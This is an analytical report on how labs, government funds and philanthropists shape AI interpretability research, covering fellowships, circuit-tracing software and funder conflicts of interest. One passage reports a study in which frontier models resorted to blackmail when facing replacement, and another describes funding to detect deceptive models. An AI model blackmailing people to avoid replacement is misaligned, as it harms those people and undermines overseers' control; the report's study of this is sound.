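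Funders tend to choose examples for variety, so these four are weak evidence about the other 56. They do show that a fund with lab money can support work very different from the labs' own. OpenAI said it wanted such work. It argued that labs have an advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders should explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's roadmap, in case today's main methods stop working. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, also called for independent teams to test different assumptions.

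It is an argument for variety, and OpenAI deserves some credit for paying for research it doesn't control. But this division of labour suits interpretability poorly, because much of the work needs access to a model's internals and, for large models, a great deal of computing. A funder following OpenAI's reasoning might therefore leave that work to the labs. Such a policy would favour outsiders with cheap or theoretical approaches over those who wanted to check a lab's findings on a model of similar size.

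### Direct grants and pooled funds compared

| | Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets topics | OpenAI, with room for others | OpenAI, with room for others | The fund, in calls on specific subjects | UK AISI with outside advisers, with room for others |
| Who picks projects or people | OpenAI | OpenAI | The body running the fund: first Meridian, now the Forum | A selection board, after expert review |
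| Is interpretability a named topic? | Yes | No | Not in the calls behind the latest awards | Yes |
| What follows the award | No known second round | Unknown, as it is a pilot | The Forum will spend the rest on narrow projects | Extra money possible but not guaranteed |
| Publication | OpenAI's team said results would be public | OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | The award announcement gives no terms | Limits decided case by case |

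Having several funders doesn't necessarily make a fund more open to interpretability. OpenAI invited interpretability proposals in 2023, when it chose projects alone, while the AI Safety Fund, backed by four developers and several philanthropies, asked for work on other topics. The Alignment Project has the best protection against a single company's preferences, because UK AISI separates funders from the people who choose projects and lets applicants propose work outside its list.

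Its grantees aren't especially free in other respects. UK AISI usually pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones, and typically holds a monthly call with each project. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. These terms could discourage researchers from dropping a method that turns out to work badly, which several people working on SAEs needed to do.

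Alignment Project grantees own what they produce, and the project gets a free licence to use it. UK AISI said that restrictions on publishing would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, and that companies backed by venture capital were more likely to face them than grantees. It advised anyone who expected to publish to check first. In its public statements, OpenAI's Superalignment team was more open, saying that grantees' work would be shared with everyone. A company's grant can therefore come with fewer conditions than a government's, even if the company has more control over who gets it.

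None of these programmes offers researchers much prospect of further funding. After its first awards, UK AISI said that applications for another round would open in summer 2026. It later said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers therefore have little to gain from changing their whole agenda to suit one of these funders, which may not be offering grants when their current funding ends. MATS fellows, by contrast, can expect their mentor's opinion to affect whether they get an extension, which is decided within months.

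## 2024 to 2026: the Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program often ends with a job offer, while grants from OpenAI and the pooled funds mostly end without a next step. Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot in which 10 to 15 people would do AI safety research with mentors from the company. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026.

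Anthropic gave two main reasons for starting the programme. In the previous year it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators and found that supporting newcomers could speed up progress on "our AI safety priorities". It also thought that developing safe AI would require diverse perspectives. These aims conflict somewhat, because people who learn research by working on a company's priorities are likely to share many of its views.

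### What fellows get

| | December 2024 | August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 2 months, with a possible 4 more | 4 months | 4 months |
| Weekly stipend in the US | $2,100 | $2,100 | $3,850 | $3,850 |
| Monthly research budget | About $10,000 | About $15,000 | About $15,000 | About $15,000 |
| Tracks | Safety | Safety | Safety and security | Five |

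Rumage (2026) calculates in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that a fellow on the current terms receives a little more than $65,000 in stipend over four months. Each fellow also gets about $60,000 for computing and other research costs, which brings the total to roughly $125,000. The first fellows could receive about $115,000 over six months, so the cost per person has hardly changed, but fellows now get the money in two-thirds of the time. If 200 fellows cost $120,000 each, Anthropic has spent about $24 million, more than twice the total of OpenAI's Superalignment grants. The true figure may be lower, since some fellows in 2025 may have left after two months.

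In April 2026 Anthropic expanded the programme to five tracks: AI safety (which includes interpretability), AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. By September the economics and societal impacts track had become the Anthropic Institute Fellows, according to USC Viterbi (2026). The systems and reinforcement learning tracks cover skills that are as useful for making models more capable as for making them safer, so Anthropic fellows are no longer necessarily safety researchers.

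Interpretability is one of six research areas in the autumn 2026 announcement, but Anthropic hasn't published the share of fellows who work on it. Mentor lists give a rough indication. At least four of the 15 mentors Anthropic named in August 2025 worked on interpretability (Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey, Samuel Marks and Trenton Bricken), but only Marks and Bricken were among the 15 it named in January 2026. If the same shares of 200 fellows worked on interpretability, that would be between 27 and 53 people. This estimate is little better than a guess, because both lists were partial and mentors may take different numbers of fellows. But even 27 people would be a large number for such a small field.

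### How a fellow ends up with a project

Constellation, a nonprofit that also hosts some OpenAI fellows, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic. In August 2025, Anthropic described a process that tested mainly technical skill. Applicants supplied references, took a 90-minute Python test and sat a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. They then discussed research ideas with a team lead for 15 minutes and spent five hours on a research exercise. Nanda, by contrast, judges applicants on their research into a problem they choose themselves.

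Anthropic therefore knows less about applicants' research interests when it admits them, and has more influence over their topics afterwards. Fellows choose from ideas pitched by Anthropic's mentors, and their projects must fit the company's research priorities. A fellow can shape the questions and experiments within a project, but someone whose best idea falls outside those priorities would do better to apply elsewhere, such as to MATS, which Anthropic doesn't run.

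The two-month term in 2025 made a mentor's opinion even more important, because fellows who wanted six months of research had to show in the first two that the collaboration was going well. Under the later four-month term, a struggling project can run longer before anyone has to decide whether to continue it.

### Working without access to Claude's internals

When the program launched, Anthropic said that all projects would use open-source models and public APIs. It now says that fellows will "primarily" use such outside tools.

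Using open models helps outside research because other people can repeat the experiments and fellows can keep working with the same models after they leave. Outside interpretability researchers can also do anything with an open model that a lab employee could, as far as their computing budget allows.

The main limitation for fellows is that they can't look inside Claude, because Anthropic's public API returns Claude's answers but not its activations. They can try Anthropic's interpretability methods on Google's or Meta's open models, but they can't check Anthropic's findings about Claude on Claude itself, the check outsiders would most like to see.

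Anthropic gives some temporary researchers more access. In its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertisement, for a separate fellowship aimed at philosophers, lawyers and other experts, it promises access to frontier models and internal evaluation tools. In November 2026 Anthropic also opened a Residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers, who will work with frontier models on problems that Anthropic researchers outline. Neither offer clearly includes access to Claude's internals, which a company has good security reasons to limit. But the Residency suggests that more senior recruits won't get a freer choice of topic.

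Anthropic expects fellows to aim for a public result such as a paper, but its application pages include no confidentiality terms or information about whether the company can review, delay or block a paper. Fellows aren't Anthropic employees (in 2025 a third-party talent partner employed them), so the restrictions in Anthropic's staff contracts may not apply to them, but a fellowship agreement could contain similar ones. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished project failed, is running late or produced something the company preferred to keep private.

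### How many publish and how many join

Anthropic has given several versions of the programme's results, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| When | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic | Fellows counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and March 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| April 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer | One earlier cohort for papers, previous cohorts for offers |
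| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined | More than 200 fellows for publications, past cohorts for jobs |

The 80% figure comes from the first cohort, according to Rumage. Anthropic described it as a result for previous cohorts in general as late as March 2026 and did not attribute it to a single cohort until April. Applicants who read the earlier advertisements may have had too favorable an impression of the program's results.

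The fall from 80% to 65% may be a real decline, since a small first cohort probably got more attention from mentors. It could also be because many of the 200 joined recently and some of their papers are still unfinished.

The hiring rate may not have fallen, because the earlier figure of 40% counts offers, while the later figure of 35% counts only people who joined. The number of people hired has grown considerably. If the first cohort had 15 people, 40% would be six offers, whereas 35% of the 200 would be about 70 hires if most had finished by autumn 2026. By contrast, MATS's early follow-up of 18 fellows found no clear case of a move to a lab's safety team.

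### Supporting talent or trying out employees

Anthropic describes the programme as a way to bring more people into the field, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The programme doesn't require a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. Anthropic says it has helped many fellows find full-time safety jobs elsewhere. Most fellows publish their work, so competitors and academics can use it.

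But the programme also works very well as a long job trial. Anthropic tells applicants that strong performance may show they would be a good fit for a full-time role. Its mentors then watch them work for four months, which reveals far more than a day of interviews. At $125,000 per fellow and a 35% hiring rate, each recruit costs the company about $357,000 in stipends and research money:

$125,000 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $357,000

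Anthropic is willing to pay its Residency participants at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so it might consider the programme's cost per hire reasonable for a researcher whose work it already knows. It also benefits from the research of fellows it doesn't hire. Recruitment could therefore justify much of the programme's cost even if Anthropic didn't care about the wider field.

A high hiring rate could mean that Anthropic trained people well and wanted to keep them, or that fellows adapted to what the company wanted. Most likely both happen, but the second matters more for Anthropic's influence on research agendas. Even if a mentor is willing to supervise a critical project, a fellow who hopes for a job may decide that extending the mentor's own method is safer.

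Anthropic has not published data on whether fellows who criticised its methods received job offers as often as equally able fellows who extended them. It might well hire the critics, since finding a serious flaw in a method takes skill, but fellows have to choose their projects without knowing whether it does.

A fellow who joins Anthropic gains access to Claude's internals and stops being an independent check on the company. Many fellows came from other fields, though, and might never have become outside interpretability researchers without the programme. Those who don't join leave with skills, contacts and often a published method. The best-known example in interpretability is a library for tracing circuits.

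### How circuit tracing works

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs. It had developed the method on an 18-layer language model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, turned the method into free software. Their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who are listed first and second on the method paper.

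The method starts by replacing part of the model. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word separately. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate the MLP. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give its two steps, in which *h* is the information going into the MLP and *m̂* is a prediction of what will come out:

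z = f(W₁h + b₁)

m̂ = W₂z + b₂

As in an SAE, the function *f* keeps the features, *z*, nonnegative, and most are zero. Unlike a transcoder, an SAE reconstructs its own input. Anthropic mostly used cross-layer transcoders, in which features from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

Next, researchers run the model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed, along with certain factors that rescale the activations. This removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features, so the total input to any feature *t* becomes a simple sum:

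input to t = Σ zₛ·w(s→t) + contributions from the prompt's words + errors + a constant

Here *z*ₛ is the strength of an earlier feature *s*, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to *t*. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature with a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 would add 2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. Each product becomes an arrow in the graph. Because the sum is exact, researchers can calculate the arrows without switching features off one at a time, a process that is slow even for small models.

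The errors are the parts of the real MLPs' output that the transcoders failed to reproduce. They appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another.

A raw graph is too dense to read, so the software removes the least influential features and arrows. A researcher then labels each remaining feature by looking at text that strongly activates it, and groups similar features together. This produces a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, which the researcher tests by changing the features and running the model again.

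### What Hanna and Piotrowski built

When the two fellows began, no public software implemented Anthropic's method. Earlier open-source tools for finding feature circuits had handled models of at most 2 billion parameters, and researchers had to build a dataset first. Hanna and Piotrowski's library needs only one prompt and works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Memory was the main obstacle, since a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library keeps large parts of them on disk and loads each part only when needed, so people can trace Google's Gemma 2 (2B) in a free online notebook. They can also trace it without writing code, through an interface that the nonprofit Decode Research built on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals.

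Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library's release on 29 May. The library depended heavily on earlier work by people at or close to the labs. It runs on Nanda's TransformerLens by default, and its first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. The fellows later trained transcoders for several of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models.

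They repeated two of Anthropic's experiments on Gemma 2 (2B), which showed that the library worked. In the first, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and the graph contained features for Texas. They multiplied the activity of those features by −4 and inserted features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, at ten times their original strength. "Sacramento" rose to 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%. In the second experiment, suppressing features for Spanish made the model finish a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

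The Dallas result is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. But the interventions were very strong, so they show that these features can control the answer, and show less clearly how much the features normally contribute to it.

Hanna and Piotrowski's careers after the project show how easily researchers can move between AI labs and outside institutions. They presented the paper in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, the older academic community's workshop. It lists Hanna's affiliation as the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski's as Anthropic.

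### Who took it up

By early August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, or roughly 100 a day since the release. Generating a graph takes a few clicks, so the total shows curiosity more than research. Other organisations put more work into the method. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that had helped with early SAE research, wrote its own library, and the interpretability company Goodfire built a version for internal use. A team at Fudan University later extended the method to cover attention, and Neuronpedia added the team's version to its site.

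Besides releasing free code, Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations understand and implement the method, according to Lin (2025) in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, was grateful for the help. The same post advertised the MATS stream run by Nanda, Google DeepMind's interpretability lead, so readers who came for Anthropic's tool also learned how to apply for a place with him.

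This was probably good for science, because a method that only its inventors can run is hard to criticise. It also meant that several of the best-equipped groups outside Anthropic spent part of 2025 on a technique Anthropic had chosen.

### What five organisations found

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a report by 18 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. Hanna and Piotrowski were among the main contributors, along with their two mentors and Nanda.

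The groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, although the behaviour in small models was often less interesting than in Claude. Gemma's graph showed the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found features that favoured larger numbers, some only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. It also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Hanna had studied the same behaviour with an older method before the fellowship and reached a somewhat different account of the computation.

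The findings on addition conflict more seriously. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, rather like the small network Nanda had studied. Attribution graphs instead show what looks like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the helix because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. If so, a transcoder can give the right outputs for every prompt and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

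They also pointed out that each graph explains only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Often, so much of the computation passes through error nodes that researchers can't trace the important parts.

Four of the teams together tested 11 types of transcoder and compared them by replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that a graph traces back to the prompt's words instead of to errors. Anthropic's cross-layer design generally scored highest, but simpler transcoders that handle one layer at a time weren't dramatically worse. That was useful for people with little computing power, because a cross-layer transcoder's memory use grows with the square of the number of layers.

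The researchers tried to improve a set of transcoders by training them further to make the altered model's predictions match the original's. The gap between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the transcoders became slightly worse at explaining the model, with their replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

For future work, Nanda and Lindsey also suggested methods other than circuit tracing: automating large numbers of probes, reading models' written reasoning at scale, or simply asking a language model to guess the mechanism. They wanted tests that would compare how quickly different tools lead researchers to a correct explanation. The joint report does not clearly contradict the doubts about transcoders that Nanda's team had expressed in March.

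### Criticism by fellows and by others

Fellows have published results that embarrass AI companies, including Anthropic. In one project, they gave 16 frontier models access to email and sensitive information in simulated companies. Models from different labs resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic advertises this project to applicants, which suggests that it doesn't punish fellows for reporting bad news about its models. But finding such failures is one of Anthropic's research priorities, so the project is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat a fellow who thought those priorities were wrong.

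Fellows' criticism of Anthropic's interpretability research has mostly been part of efforts to improve its methods. Hanna and Piotrowski were open about the problems with error nodes and attention, and about how much manual labelling the graphs require, but they wanted other people to use the technique. Their software also lets sceptics test the method themselves, which is probably a bigger contribution to independent criticism than a critical paper would have been. Two other projects by fellows, persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, study the character of language models, which is also of obvious interest to Anthropic as the maker of Claude.

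*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, posed a more basic challenge. It found that a model's ordinary MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features did. On a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. Anthropic had acknowledged from the start that researchers could draw graphs with raw neurons, but expected some loss from doing so. If that loss is small, outsiders could trace circuits in any open model without waiting for someone to train transcoders for it, and would depend much less on the models that Anthropic's fellows and Google DeepMind have chosen to support.

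## 2021 to 2026: philanthropic funders and their ties to the labs

Philanthropists paid for Nanda's independent research, supported members of Cunningham's SAE team, and provide almost all of MATS's funding. None of this money came from a frontier lab's budget, but some philanthropic funders have asked lab researchers what to fund, and others have invested in labs or gone to work for them.

The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a way for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to give away Moskovitz's fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has a programme specifically for interpretability. The Long-Term Future Fund is a smaller grantmaker.

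### A lab researcher writes a funder's call

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on AI alignment, and Olah (2021), who joined Anthropic that year, wrote the section on interpretability.

He argued that tests catch the problems developers think to look for, but finding the others might require reading a network the way engineers read code. He proposed fully reverse-engineering one modern network as a distant goal. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, explaining about 30% of its neurons. The largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model.

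Olah suggested finding more features and circuits, extending the approach to larger models, and dealing with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. All three directions continued his team's research. He was open to other ideas but expected most of the work to resemble Circuits.

This is the clearest case of a lab researcher's priorities reaching outside researchers through philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy had a good reason to ask Olah, who knew more about this kind of research than almost anyone. But the academics who had been studying language models since 2016 would probably have written a very different section, giving applicants a different idea of what the funder wanted.

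### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered technical AI safety more broadly. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, more than three times what it had spent on technical alignment and oversight in all of 2024. It listed 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger.

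One starred area was using interpretability for practical tasks, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. The detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), required applicants to compare their methods with the strongest "black-box" alternatives, such as prompting.

Another starred area, recommended to researchers with a strong theoretical background, was estimating how often a model will do something very rare. If a model misbehaves once in a billion ordinary conversations, testers would need about a billion random tries to see it happen once. A technique called importance sampling tries suspicious inputs more often, then corrects for having done so:

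estimated rate = average of B(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here *B*(x) is 1 if the model misbehaves on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't, *p*(x) is the input's probability in ordinary use, and *q*(x) is its probability in the test. An input that is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in ordinary use therefore counts for a thousandth as much.

The alternative to importance sampling is to study the usual distribution of a model's activations and extrapolate to the region where it would misbehave. Importance sampling did better in the one comparison Open Philanthropy cited, but the funder was still more interested in extrapolation because it might work for behaviour too rare for importance sampling to find. This line of research came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, so not all the work the funder favoured came from labs.

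Open Philanthropy also invited work on probes, small "toy" models, benchmarks for interpretability methods, and models that do more of their reasoning in writing. It called SAEs a significant breakthrough but wanted to diversify beyond them. Applicants proposing a new way to find features had to explain which weakness of SAEs and similar methods it would address. Open Philanthropy preferred substantially different methods to small improvements.

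It discouraged proposals to build more transparent models from scratch. It thought the idea had attracted more interest than its practical prospects justified, and admitted it might not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. In 2021, by contrast, Olah had welcomed models designed to be interpretable, provided they performed as well as ordinary ones and were as easy to train.

The funder also set a high bar for conceptual work, including critiques of research agendas. It cited Segerie's criticism of interpretability as an example of such work, so it knew and respected the critics. Even so, a grant to write a similar critique would have been harder to get than a grant to improve a probe.

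Open Philanthropy drew up the list with unnamed "technical advisors", so outsiders can't tell how many worked at labs. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew. It referred applicants to an Anthropic post for more of the reasons to study the use of probes for monitoring.

The deadline for Open Philanthropy's call was 15 April 2025, less than three weeks after Google DeepMind's team announced that it was stepping back from SAEs. Open Philanthropy therefore almost certainly wrote the call before the announcement. It may have heard lab researchers' doubts in private or reached the same view from the published evidence, which was already discouraging. Either way, outsiders could see that a major funder wanted alternatives to SAEs before Google DeepMind announced its change.

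### Schmidt Sciences' interpretability programme

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for the narrower goal of detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them away from it. It was looking for cases where a model's output contradicts what the model internally represents as true. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, and said that good results from this pilot might lead to a much larger investment.

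Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that outperformed ones that don't use a model's weights. It excluded research on SAE training objectives unless applicants also tested whether the work improved monitoring or steering. It also excluded general auditing tools and ways to draw out a model's full abilities, unless the work assessed deception. Open Philanthropy had starred drawing out a model's full abilities as a practical use of interpretability, so the two funders' priorities were not identical. Researchers whose projects didn't fit could apply to Schmidt Sciences' wider programme on trustworthy AI, which offered up to $5 million.

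The funder was also interested in negative results showing where ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability-based steering. This is a welcome safeguard against research following fashion, because grantees can report that the favoured approach failed and still do what the funder asked.

| | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
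| Main aim | Turn networks into algorithms people can read | Make interpretability useful, with some basic research | Detect and reduce deception |
| Topics it favoured | Circuits, larger models, overlapping features | Practical applications, estimates of rare misbehaviour | Monitoring, steering and uses of both |
| Topics it discouraged or excluded | None by name | More transparent model designs | SAE training and general auditing with no test on deception |
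| Who shaped it | Olah, who joined Anthropic that year | Staff and unnamed advisers | Staff, with outside reviewers judging proposals |

Schmidt Sciences also had access to lab researchers' views. Peter Hase, who works on its interpretability programme, previously worked at Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase* page. The 2025 review of the field's open problems, which Apollo Research prepared for Schmidt Sciences, also had lab co-authors. But that review covered far more than deception, so Schmidt Sciences must have had other reasons for focusing on deception. One, according to its *AI Interpretability* page, is that deceptive behaviour is becoming more common in frontier models and is an ideal target for tools that show what a model is thinking.

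### Paying for MATS

Open Philanthropy's support for MATS has grown sharply. It recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort, $2,641,368 in November 2023 (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, 2023), and $3,382,029 in June 2024 (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024). It lists a further $2,321,550 for research expenses in the Winter 2024-25 cohort. In 2025, MATS received about $20.0 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

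That was 96% of the cash MATS received that year, up from about 65% in 2024. The real rise is probably smaller, because in 2024 MATS also got $1.5 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that used to handle its finances. The nonprofit had received Open Philanthropy's grant for MATS the previous November. If all of that $1.5 million originally came from Open Philanthropy, the 2024 share was 89%.

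The published grant descriptions mention alignment, interpretability and governance but no particular methods. Funders can still affect the choice of methods, because MATS's capacity has depended partly on their enthusiasm for its mentors. A well-known lab researcher helps MATS raise money and then, as a mentor, chooses fellows and influences their projects.

Ryan Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that rate, an extra $1 million would pay for about 25 fellows. If 23% of them had interpretability mentors, as in Winter 2024-25, the money would add about six interpretability researchers.

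This arrangement benefits the lab. Anthropic spends about $125,000 on each person in its own fellowship, but when an Anthropic employee mentors through MATS, philanthropists cover most of the cost. The company gives up some of its employee's time and gains a say in what an outside researcher studies. The fellow also benefits, since they might otherwise have no mentor.

Dependence on one funder is a separate risk. MATS would be hard pressed to replace Coefficient Giving's support if it lost interest, since no other donor on MATS's list for 2025 gave a twentieth as much. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it provides too large a share of AI safety philanthropy, and has asked other donors to correct its "blind spots".

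### People and investments in common

The best-known link between a funder and a lab is Holden Karnofsky. According to Fortune (2025), Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. At Anthropic he led the development of its revised safety policy, which came out in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

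Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He decided to accept shares in the company despite the conflict of interest, but planned to reconsider as he learned more about the role. A former member of the MATS team now manages Anthropic's outside partnerships on AI safety, according to Kidd.

Some philanthropists have also owned part of a lab. Jaan Tallinn led the round in which Anthropic raised its first $124 million, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested (Anthropic, 2021). All three have since paid for AI safety research, and Tallinn and Schmidt have given some of their money to funds that the labs also contributed to.

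Tallinn invested again in Anthropic's second round, which Sam Bankman-Fried led. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and donated to AI safety causes. Before FTX collapsed, it put $500 million into Anthropic. It is no longer an investor, and its administrators sold a stake for $884 million to repay customers. The 2021 announcement doesn't show how much Moskovitz or Schmidt invested, or what either owns now.

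These links don't show that anyone traded a grant for a favour. An investor in Anthropic has little stake in whether a student trains a probe or an SAE. The conflict of interest would be more serious if a grantee wanted to show that Claude was dangerously deceptive, because a convincing result could lower the company's value.

The links also make it easier for lab researchers and grantmakers to hear and trust each other's opinions. A grantmaker can sensibly ask a former colleague which projects look promising. But if most grantmakers have former colleagues at the same lab, its researchers may advise several funders that are supposed to be independent.

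Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. It says these ties bring useful knowledge as well as conflicts, and that the policy aims to handle such cases openly and fairly. The public version is only a summary, so outsiders can't easily check how well the policy works for a particular grant.

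Anthropic's revised policy calls for independent bodies to review its safety claims and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has admitted that Anthropic's employees could complicate this by becoming a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

Critics doubt that such safeguards are enough. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore's group has a grievance, and a grantmaker could reject a protest group for many other reasons, but a funder will struggle to refute the charge if it keeps its reasons private.

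### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Daniela Amodei told Fortune that philanthropy is part of how they think the company should be run.

In March 2026, Transformer estimated what this might be worth. It used a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion:

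7 × 1.8% × $380 billion × 80% ≈ $38 billion

That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its whole history. According to Fortune, by June 2026 Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had confidentially filed to go public. At that valuation, the same calculation gives about $97 billion, which may be too high because any shares issued since the Forbes estimate would reduce each founder's percentage.

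Employees also have money to give. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. The company also matches donations. According to one employee, it matches three to one for people who joined relatively early, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later recruits, on up to a quarter. If a hypothetical early employee with $10 million in shares gave away $5 million, the company would add $15 million, and charities would receive $20 million.

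Recorded gifts are tiny by comparison, and those that Transformer had identified by March 2026 were political. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to four politicians' campaigns. The employee who described the matching scheme said that colleagues had already made some very substantial arrangements, but that most were still confidential. Some staff had used money from earlier share sales to pay for more stock options, hoping to have more to donate later.

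Everything else is a forecast. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and rich people often take years to start giving on a large scale. Much of the money may go to malaria prevention and other causes unrelated to AI. But interpretability is a small field, so even a small share would matter. One thousandth of $97 billion would be $97 million, more than twice the budget for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

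New donors would not necessarily bring new views on what to fund. Coefficient Giving now invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join funds it manages, and Transformer expects Coefficient Giving and similar advisers, such as Longview Philanthropy, to handle some of the Anthropic money. If they do, the same grantmakers will choose among the same applicants with a larger budget. Transformer has a stake in this, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder and Longview has donated to its publisher, but it discloses both ties and is fairly critical of Coefficient Giving's dominance.

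### How donors could favour the same work without coordinating

Some people in the effective altruism movement worry about what happens when a lab's employees become the main donors to the organisations that study and oversee it. They don't suspect a conspiracy. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who care about AI safety join Anthropic and become rich from its shares.
2. They share colleagues, friends and sources of information, so their ideas about useful safety research grow more alike.
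3. Each gives to whatever seems most useful, often on the advice of the same few organisations.
4. Groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans grow. Groups that want to stop the company, or to put it under outside control, get little.
5. Nonprofits come to depend on this money and find it harder to publish anything that would seriously hurt their donors, even if no donor ever complains.

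This closely resembles the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described, except that the donors are individuals rather than a company. It can happen even if donors aren't selfish, since someone who has watched a colleague use probes to catch a misbehaving model has an honest reason to fund more research on probes.

Proponents of the argument admit that several things could prevent this outcome. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and some disagree with the company. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations, have begun to fund AI safety and governance work. Grantmakers may also have better internal safeguards than outsiders can see.

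Under one proposed test, the worry would be borne out if, within five years, money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than average. It would prove wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and research led to binding limits on Anthropic. However, both funding thresholds could be met at once, for example if Anthropic money made up 45% of the total and non-industry money 55%.

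Some nonprofits already limit the donations they accept. METR, which evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from lab employees. FAR.AI also makes grants, so a gift to it could support other researchers.

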